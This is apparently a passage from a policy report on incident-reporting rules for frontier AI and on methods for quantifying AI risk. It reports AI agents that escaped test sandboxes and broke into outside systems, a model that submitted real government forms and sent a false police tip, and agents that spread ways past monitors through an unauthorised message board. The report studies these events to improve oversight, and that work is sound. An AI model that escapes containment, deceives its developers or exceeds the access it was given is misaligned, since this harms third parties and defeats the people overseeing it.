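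*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final amendments kept the 72-hour limit while bringing much of the rest of New York's law closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement that predates those amendments, describes a reasonable-belief trigger like the one in Illinois.

An incident report can be very short. California's form must record the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* and IRMI, an insurance publisher, list the same four items for New York's form. A developer might mention the model's name or the cause in its statement, but neither state requires it to. They also don't require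 the number of times the developer had run the model under similar conditions, which an analyst would need to calculate a rate.

California's emergency office must review developers' reports. It may also review reports from the public, so a company hacked by an AI agent can file one itself. But the law does not let the office demand logs or interview engineers. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

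There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, but anonymity is much harder to preserve among a few developers than among the thousands of pilots who send reports to NASA each month. If five companies ran a certain kind of model and two had incidents, a useful description of either incident might identify the company, so the state may be able to publish little more than a count.

Correcting the threshold could also be slow. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not schedule a similar review of what counts as a critical safety incident. The Illinois agency can recommend changes to any part of that state's law, but its first report isn't due until January 2029.

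In California, a large developer (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their published safety frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to incidents. These audits could reveal that a company has no working system for detecting incidents, but they won't cover the incident reports themselves.

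### New demands from Washington

In October 2026 the federal government began to ask for reports too. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted forms to a live State Department website during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for artificial intelligence.) A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report breaches and other incidents to the government.

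The task force made the demand in a statement, which did not itself create a statutory duty, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means immediately after the event happens, after a monitor flags it or after engineers understand it.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they build on existing cybersecurity guidance and on NIST's own experience of testing frontier models. They contain two definitions, which National Law Review sets out:

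- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge.
- A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Neither definition requires harm. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find weaknesses in a simulated network. If the agent breaks out onto the real internet, that is a control incident even if it never touches anyone else's computer. If it finds a way out but a second filter stops it, the event could be a near miss. California's law would probably cover neither event unless the agent also deceived the developer.

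An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This separates two engineering problems, but investigators must work out why an agent acted before they can classify the event. That could be difficult when agents influence one another. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, some agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind with instructions, and it isn't obvious whether the later agents acted on their own. "Significant" is also vague, so two companies could apply it differently to the same behaviour.

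After making any reports the law requires, companies may voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Under the practices, developers should also keep tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, including actions blocked by a safeguard. A developer with such logs could probably also count its runs, but National Law Review's summary of the reporting practices mentions only the incidents, the agents' unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them.

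State law can make federal guidance binding. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then choose to follow that instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. The October practices would be poor candidates for designation as they stand, because the additional reporting to NIST and the NSA is voluntary. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal rules must also require independent audits.

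NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part may cover attacks on AI systems, and another misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, the agency intends to examine what information companies should share and to set up a community for exchanging lessons, but its road map has no deadlines.

### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" and allow independent evaluation of their models, among other duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said what counts as a frontier AI company or an incident, or how quickly companies must report incidents. The announcement gave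 no starting date.

The plan followed a rapid review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered a government health website. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within set time limits. If Australia adopts this requirement, its law could cover events that no American state law covers. A parliamentary committee was due to deliver its full report on AI by 30 November, so the details may change.

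### Why California and Europe treated the Hugging Face breach differently

In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what they did. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

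The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

According to GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is understandable given the law's wording. The first and third forms of critical safety incident require a death or injury, and none is known to have occurred. The second requires harm on a catastrophic scale.

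The fourth form is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception may not apply. The agents also communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. But this form covers a broken rule only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A different official could plausibly have decided that 700 agents cooperating in an attack on a real company met that standard.

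Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the breach in California if it had qualified, or until 23 July under a 72-hour rule.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act. Serious harm to property is enough under that Act, with no billion-dollar minimum. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifically includes serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted it had a legal duty to report, because a company may notify a regulator simply to be safe.

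Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One possible gap is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The duty to report an escape could depend on whether the developer had begun selling the model, even though the damage could be the same either way. The exemption matters because all the main incidents of 2026 described here occurred in training or testing.

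OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. These investigations produced specific lessons for developers, but GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. METR's title, for example, describes a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. That scope seems to leave out questions about the company, such as who at OpenAI approved the test's network settings and whether earlier tests had given warnings. The President's Commission asked questions of this kind after Three Mile Island.

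METR and Redwood could not compel OpenAI to hand over documents or make its staff testify, so they could examine only what OpenAI agreed to share. The AI Act would not have solved this problem, because it doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons across the industry.

The investigation of one breach also cannot establish how often such breaches happen. In this case, 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 percent, joined one attack after exchanging messages with each other. That percentage does not measure the chance of an escape, and all of the agents might stay inside the test if OpenAI ran it again. To estimate that chance, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tests had ended without an escape.

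### How long the victims waited

Other incidents took much longer to come to light. The next table includes delays and a few other details from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services. His figures for the Medicare and Gemini cases are best treated as provisional.

| Event | When | How it came to light | Delay | Reporting duty |
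|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | 7 to 9 days until OpenAI identified the source | OpenAI notified the EU; below California's threshold |
| OpenAI agent accessed files linked to an Australian Medicare data portal | June | OpenAI notified the government | 84 days (Mitiga's figure) | No Australian AI reporting law; apparently below California's threshold |
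| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | More than three months to public disclosure in the earliest case | Apparently below California's threshold; EU duty if the harm was serious |
| Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic reported it | About five months from the first filing to public disclosure | None apparent |
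| Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic detected it in late September | About 11 weeks until the police knew | None apparent |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | May | Google confirmed it | About four months (Mitiga's figure) | Apparently below California's threshold; EU duty if the harm was serious |

Meta has disclosed incidents as well, according to the Mitiga executive, but he does not describe them individually.

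iTnews reports that the agent in the Medicare case reached public and non-public files, and that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate. Its home affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit. A 72-hour rule might not have made OpenAI report sooner, because the time limit would depend on when the company noticed what its agent had done.

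The false police tip shows more clearly how detection delay differs from reporting delay. An Anthropic model sent the tip on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to detect it. Anthropic told the police in early October, within about ten days of detecting it, so detection accounted for roughly nine tenths of the total delay. If the event had been reportable and Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September, a report on 1 October would have met a 72-hour deadline, even though the tip was by then more than ten weeks old. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Better monitoring could have prevented most of the delay, far more than shorter legal deadlines would have.

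The California and Illinois laws also do not require a developer to tell the people or organisations its model has affected, unless the duty to warn an authority of imminent danger happens to cover them. The voluntary federal practices recommend telling them, including third parties that were not the agent's final target. A late warning can also make it harder for victims to investigate because, according to the Mitiga executive, companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that hears of a breach after 84 days has six days to save the earliest records, and one that hears after four months may have lost them.

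The visa applications did little damage. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident under the October definition. It would also be useful to study, because a model that treats a real website as an acceptable substitute for a broken test could do so again where the consequences are worse. Yet the developer would probably not have to report it under any of the laws in the first table.

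The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July had a different immediate cause. According to the Mitiga executive, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. A report that recorded only the agents' harmful actions, and not the human configuration error, could lead other developers to adjust their models while leaving their own test networks open.

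### What the disclosures can be used to count

The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally from company reports and documented cases is more than 80. Part of the gap may arise because one disclosure can describe several agents, each of which took several actions. The same problem produced three different counts in the AI Security Institute's test. He estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

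The totals also depend on how hard each company looks. Anthropic disclosed several incidents together, and a developer that searches months of old logs will find more incidents than a developer that waits for complaints. If two companies' agents cause the same number of incidents, but the first company detects 80 percent of them and the second detects 20 percent, the first will appear four times as dangerous. Regulators who ranked developers by number of disclosures would penalize the company that did more to find its failures.

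Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate without the number of tasks run. Eighty incidents between July and October would be a rate of 80 per million if developers had run a million comparable agent tasks, but 0.8 per million if they had run 100 million. An analyst could not determine which figure was closer from the reports required by the rules in the first table.

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. California's emergency office would learn little from thousands of notices about agents opening the wrong file, and vague categories can flood an agency with reports that nobody can compare, as critics of CISA's draft rule have argued. SB 53's opening findings also state that the law aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the law has no second tier in which developers record less serious events, as oil companies do with minor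 leaks. California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, could therefore contain no incidents for a year in which agents from at least three developers broke into other organisations' systems.

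## How are frontier AI risks quantified without such data, and what could incidents add?

The reports that developers must file don't show how often their models ran without trouble. People who estimate the risks of frontier AI therefore take their numbers from other sources, mainly data on past crimes committed without AI, capability test scores, and expert opinion. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed attempts.

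### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those parts for attackers who have no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
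5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For a misuse scenario, the parts fit together much as they do in FAIR:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The group steals the company's data, encrypts its systems and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000. The baseline inputs are as follows.

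| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Gets into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Runs malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gains administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finds the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moves to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collects data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
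| Keeps control of its malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Gets the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypts the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Gets the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each percentage is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attempt succeeds technically and a 1.9 percent chance that the victim also pays. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would collect about 38 ransoms, or $3.8 million at $100,000 each. The full model is meant to estimate other economic damage as well.

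The estimate is very uncertain. Varying only the number of groups across its range would move the result from about 4 ransoms a year to about 150. If all the inputs vary independently, a rough calculation gives a 90 percent range whose upper end is around a hundred times its lower end.

### Where the baseline comes from

A baseline drawn from history still contains a good deal of judgement. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started by assuming there were 700 affiliates, criminals who attack with ransomware rented from a larger gang. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups of the right skill, that 40 percent of those groups attacked companies of this size, and that 40 percent of the remaining groups both stole and encrypted data. They then used industry surveys to estimate that about 29 percent of attackers got in through software flaws, which left roughly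 ten groups.

They had three estimates of how many attempts a group makes each year (150, 350 and 400) and chose 200. The lowest was based on how much work ten people could do. The estimate of 350 was based on the assumptions that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year and that about one attempt in ten succeeds, so a group of ten makes about 350 attempts.

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing such numbers lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. For example, an expert could question the estimate of 350 attempts because some of its evidence counts successful attacks per person and some counts them per affiliate, such as the roughly three a year for affiliates of the LockBit gang. In this model, an affiliate is the whole ten-person group. If three or four successes a year is the right figure for a group, the estimate falls from 350 attempts to 35,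 which is below the model's 5th percentile. The estimate also depends on the assumed success rate, so the number of attempts and the chance of success are not independent inputs.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The indicators in the cyber study are two sets of hacking problems. Cybench has 40 exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five problems from each set. For each problem, they asked experts what would happen to each part of the scenario if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems up to that difficulty.

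Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A full set of answers for this one scenario consisted of about 50 such estimates, and the process took weeks or months.

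Small changes in the answers compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the first three attack steps by a quarter and the number of groups by half, expected harm would nearly triple.

The simulation turns each expert's answers into curves. For probabilities it uses Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups it uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$, a highest value $b$ and a mean of

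$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's curves. This preserves disagreement between experts. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing answers from different experts would hide this pattern and make the final range too narrow.

Because experts' time is scarce, the researchers used human answers only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts. When they tested both methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the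 simulated one. The human distribution also had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the middle half of the outcomes, so a decision-maker who saw only the mean would see a number driven by a few very bad possibilities.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. In the other two it appeared to reduce the risk, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attackers ranges from 0 to 60, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 16.7. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The model then shows a 40 percent drop in attackers, even though the expert did not predict one.

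The largest increase was in a phishing scenario, in which amateurs trick people with fake messages. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests phishing. The simulated experts justified the increase by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails, which is plausible but has little to do with the benchmark scores meant to inform the estimate. Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers can get around any safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

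### Networks, bands and imagined disasters

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a more general use of Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind, built around the steps of one attack. The proposed networks would also include defences and other conditions, and would estimate whether a risk has crossed a set threshold.

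Bayesian networks are easy to update with new evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model can run a certain attack unaided, and a test gives a positive result for 90 percent of models that can and 10 percent of those that can't. A positive result raises the chance to 69 percent. If the yearly probability of a serious attack is 5 percent when the model is capable and 0.5 percent otherwise, the overall estimate rises from 1.4 to 3.6 percent. But each yes-or-no cause of a variable doubles the number of probabilities somebody has to supply, so a variable with ten causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

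In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors look for ways in which a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm, including through incompetence. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm only roughly, in bands that span orders of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood of harm is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone would misuse it if it did, and that the misuse would lead to harm. If these are 50, 1 and 2 percent, the result is 1 in 10,000.

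Bands are a reasonable way to express estimates too uncertain to give as exact figures, but they are less useful for judging safeguards. If a band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a safeguard that cut the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 800 would leave it in the same band, while one that cut it from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100 would move it to the band below.

*Dark Speculation* proposes another method, for catastrophes that analysts have not yet imagined in detail. One group writes the scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US terrorism-insurance programme is a partial precedent, since insurers price imagined events in its annual data call. An insurer can estimate the cost of a bomb at a particular address without any record of past bombs, because it knows which buildings and workers it covers there. It still has to use judgement to estimate the chance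 of a bomb. For AI, the cost would probably be hard to estimate too, because one faulty model could affect thousands of companies, and insurers may not know which of their customers depend on it.

### Checking a model of something that has not happened

These methods arrange expert judgement differently, but none of them shows whether the judgement is right. For common crimes, later damage figures may help. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures barely move, analysts will know they have to review the model. But reported damage differs a lot between sources, which weakens this test. Jackson and colleagues also warn that as criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to find out what they would have achieved without it. The baseline will therefore go out of date.

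There are no catastrophes to compare risk estimates with. The absence of a disaster is some evidence, and Murray and colleagues mention that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency, but the limit is loose. By the rule of three, 25 years without an attack would exclude only rates above 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. That record would also come from a period when attackers had no help from advanced AI.

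Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see how much it affects the conclusion, since an error matters less in an input that hardly affects it. They can also test single parts of a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a task. If experts had said that AI would double the success rate and the study found no difference, the analysts would have to lower that part of the estimate.

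Another option is to run several risk models of the same risk. Agreement between them is reassuring if they use different evidence, but as in the chemical industry, assessments that share a source can agree and still be wrong. That could happen here if the modellers all consult similar experts. Using AI models to simulate experts adds a further problem, because their estimates of the danger from AI reflect their training. A more capable model might even slightly bias its answers if it could tell what they were for.

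Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds, since they cover only some possible scenarios. That makes the estimates a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### A precursor calculation for AI agents

The NRC's precursor method starts from an actual event and estimates how likely the remaining steps to an accident were. Nobody has the records to do this properly for AI, so every number in the following example is hypothetical.

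A developer runs 10 million agent tasks in a year, all under similar conditions, and finds 40 control incidents. An audit of the logs shows that in 10 of the 40, monitoring failed to stop the agent before it reached someone else's system. In 2 of those 10, the agent broke in. Neither break-in led to a disaster, which the developer defines as more than $1 billion of damage. The developer asks a panel of experts to estimate how likely a break-in is to lead to one.

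| Step | Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control incident | 40 in 10 million runs | 4 per million | 2.9 to 5.4 per million |
| Monitoring fails | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| Outside defences fail | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| Break-in becomes a disaster | Expert judgement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

The expected number of disasters in a year is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{4}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.002$$

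or a chance of about 1 in 500. Multiplying all the lower limits together, and then all the upper ones, would give too wide an interval, because the four estimates are unlikely to err in the same direction. Treating each as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a range of roughly 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 40.

Most of that width comes from the experts' estimates. If the developer knew the first three numbers exactly, the range would still be 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. More incident reports of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow the final estimate. The developer would need 3,000 break-ins without a disaster to show, from that record alone, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 break-ins become disasters. At two break-ins a year, that would take 1,500 years.

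The incident data replace a broad question, how likely an AI disaster is, with a narrower one, how far a break-in would spread, on which experts have some evidence from ordinary cyberattacks. The data also show where better protection would help. If the developer cut its monitoring failure rate from 25 percent to 5 percent, the estimated risk would fall by four fifths. This holds whatever the chance that a break-in leads to disaster, as long as the break-ins prevented were as dangerous on average as the rest.

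That condition may not hold. Better monitoring might stop clumsy agents and miss the few that were most likely to do serious damage.

### When barriers fail together

In the example, the developer counted the first three steps in order in the same set of incidents, so the count of two break-ins out of 40 holds whether or not the barriers tend to fail together. The multiplication becomes dangerous when an analyst tests each barrier separately and then combines the results.

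Suppose 10 percent of the agents involved in control incidents are much more capable than the rest. Separate tests on the same mix of agents would give the averages in the right-hand column.

| Barrier failure | Ordinary agents (90%) | Highly capable agents (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fails | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Outside defences fail | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Break-in becomes a disaster | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |

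Multiplying the averages gives the same answer as before, a 1 in 20,000 chance that an incident ends in disaster. Calculating the chance for each group and then averaging gives about 1 in 2,400. At 40 incidents a year, the yearly risk is 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 500. Nearly all of that risk comes from the highly capable agents, which get past every barrier for the same reason.

This is the AI counterpart of bad fuel stopping both of a reactor's emergency generators. Other shared causes are possible. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may overlook the same kind of behaviour. Agents can also share what they learn, as they did through the unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face attack, so hundreds can soon use one agent's way past a barrier.

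Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. SaferAI's method accounts for some of them by estimating each step's probability given success at the previous step, and by basing the estimates on benchmark scores, which partly capture a model's general ability. Modelling every dependency explicitly is harder. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45, and each pair may need another estimate that nobody has data for. Incident records could help if they described what happened at every barrier, because investigators could then count how often two barriers failed in the same event.

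### Do small failures predict large ones?

The precursor calculation assumes that disasters begin the same way as the lesser events people can count. Safety engineers have argued about this assumption for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

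Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes. A factory might have 290 slips and 10 gas leaks a year, of which only the leaks could kill anyone. Halving the slips with better floors would cut total accidents by 48 percent without making a death less likely. In a similar way, BP's managers at Texas City took false comfort from a low rate of personal injuries.

Most AI incidents may be slips in this sense. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has misunderstood its task, and a thousand such cases may not help predict whether an agent would deliberately evade its operator. The worst disaster might also involve something no earlier model could do, in which case there would be no smaller incidents of the same kind to count.

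Models also change too fast for the counts to build up. If the developer in the example replaced its model every three months, each version would produce about 10 control incidents. The 95 percent interval for one version's rate would be about 2.1 to 7.1 per million runs, compared with 2.9 to 5.4 for the full year. The figures for later barriers would lose even more precision, since most versions would have one break-in or none.

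These are good reasons to reject a fixed ratio between small events and disasters, but weaker objections to counting precursors, because a precursor has to lie on a known path to the disaster. In the factory, an analyst would count the gas leaks and ignore the slips. For AI, the analyst would count agents that got past a safeguard and ignore those that only did their task badly. This requires reports detailed enough to tell the two apart, and counting would still miss any path that no agent has yet taken.

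### Using incidents to test parts of a model

Incidents can also show that part of an estimate is wrong, and this takes far less data than estimating a disaster rate. Suppose the developer had claimed before release that its monitoring would miss only 5 percent of control incidents, or about 2 of 40. If the claim were true, the chance of missing 10 or more would be less than 1 in 40,000. The audit would therefore refute the claim within a year, though it couldn't show whether the final risk was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

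A single event, such as an agent filing real visa applications when its practice form failed to load, can reveal a scenario that a risk model is missing. Larger collections can help analysts choose which scenarios to model. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and others chose representative attacks based on more than 12,000 incidents of attackers using AI. They then looked for the most expensive steps in each attack and measured how much AI reduced their cost.

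Records of failed attempts may be the most valuable data on misuse. Criminals and their victims mostly reveal attacks that succeeded, so the ransomware model estimated attempts from successes. Developers can see some of the failures because their logs contain requests from people trying to use a model for an attack. These logs would leave out anyone who runs an open model on their own computers, but they could improve estimates of attempts by everyone else.

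Analysts can use such evidence only if they know which assumption it affects. Workshop participants wanted every number in a risk model to come with its assumptions, the evidence for them and a level of confidence. The ransomware scenario, for example, uses an average ransom of around $100,000, but Murray and colleagues also cite figures showing that LockBit's affiliates averaged about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the gang. If $5,000 were typical of all such groups, the yearly ransom total would fall from $3.8 million to less than $200,000, even if every estimate of the attackers' skill stayed the same.

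## Why has frontier AI not developed these institutions?

Developers already hold much of the information that could correct these risk models, but they have reasons to keep it to themselves, and no outside body collects it. AI systems are also harder to count than flights or reactors. The field's youth may be another reason, since other industries took decades to build their institutions.

### Fear of lawsuits

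McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks companies avoid recording harms mainly because they fear lawsuits. Someone suing for damages has to show harm. An engineer's honest account of how a product hurt people is excellent evidence of that, and a court can order the company to hand it over. The danger became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial while about 2,000 other cases awaited the outcome. McGregor says many companies instead collect some of the same information through complaints and bug reports, without calling anything a harm.

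Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because people can sue airlines, hospitals and chemical companies too. Four AI developers also disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. But the main cases arose in training or testing, where no customer had been injured. Lawyers discouraging reports of harm to customers would produce this pattern, but so would developers watching their tests more closely than ordinary use, which they may do.

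Executives could even lose their insurance because of written records. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the investor David Sacks, a member of the new White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might sometimes deny cover for a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally. Sacks saw this as a way to strengthen a voluntary agreement on safety controls, but an executive might respond by making sure that nobody writes the problem down.

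Developers' policies also limit what outsiders can report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only a minority of AI companies' rules for researchers who find flaws in their products explicitly accepted reports of harmful outputs. OpenAI put such problems "strictly out of scope", partly because solving them usually takes significant research. This rule is reasonable for a scheme designed to fix individual bugs, but it excludes some of the most common failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 percent of the 319 public incidents that affected the companies in the study.

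### Sharing with rivals

A developer that investigates a failure and publishes the cause pays the whole cost, while its competitors can use the findings for free. Suppose a $10 million investigation prevents $30 million of losses spread evenly among five developers. The developer that pays for it saves only $6 million, so it loses $4 million overall, although the five together gain $20 million.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) argues that this is why companies underinvest in preparing for failures, and that uncertainty makes the problem worse. It cites experiments in which people had to contribute enough to a common effort to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. AI developers also disagree about how large the danger is, partly because they lack the data that cooperation would produce.

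Nuclear operators were also tempted to let others pay, but American law gave them a stake in each other's safety. According to the personal blog aashishreddy, every operator would owe an extra premium after a major accident at any plant, which is partly why they set up INPO. AI developers have no such arrangement. A serious accident at one company might lead to restrictions on all of them, but its customers might also switch to its competitors.

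Even so, rival developers do share some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum says the exchange has made members' models safer, but outsiders can't check this because the exchange is confidential.

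None of this requires members to report how many tasks their models ran. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that near misses belong mainly in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also wants these channels to concentrate on useful signals. He warned Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that important signals could get lost in a growing volume of technical information. That is good advice for a warning system, but calculating an incident rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong.

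### Why usage figures stay private

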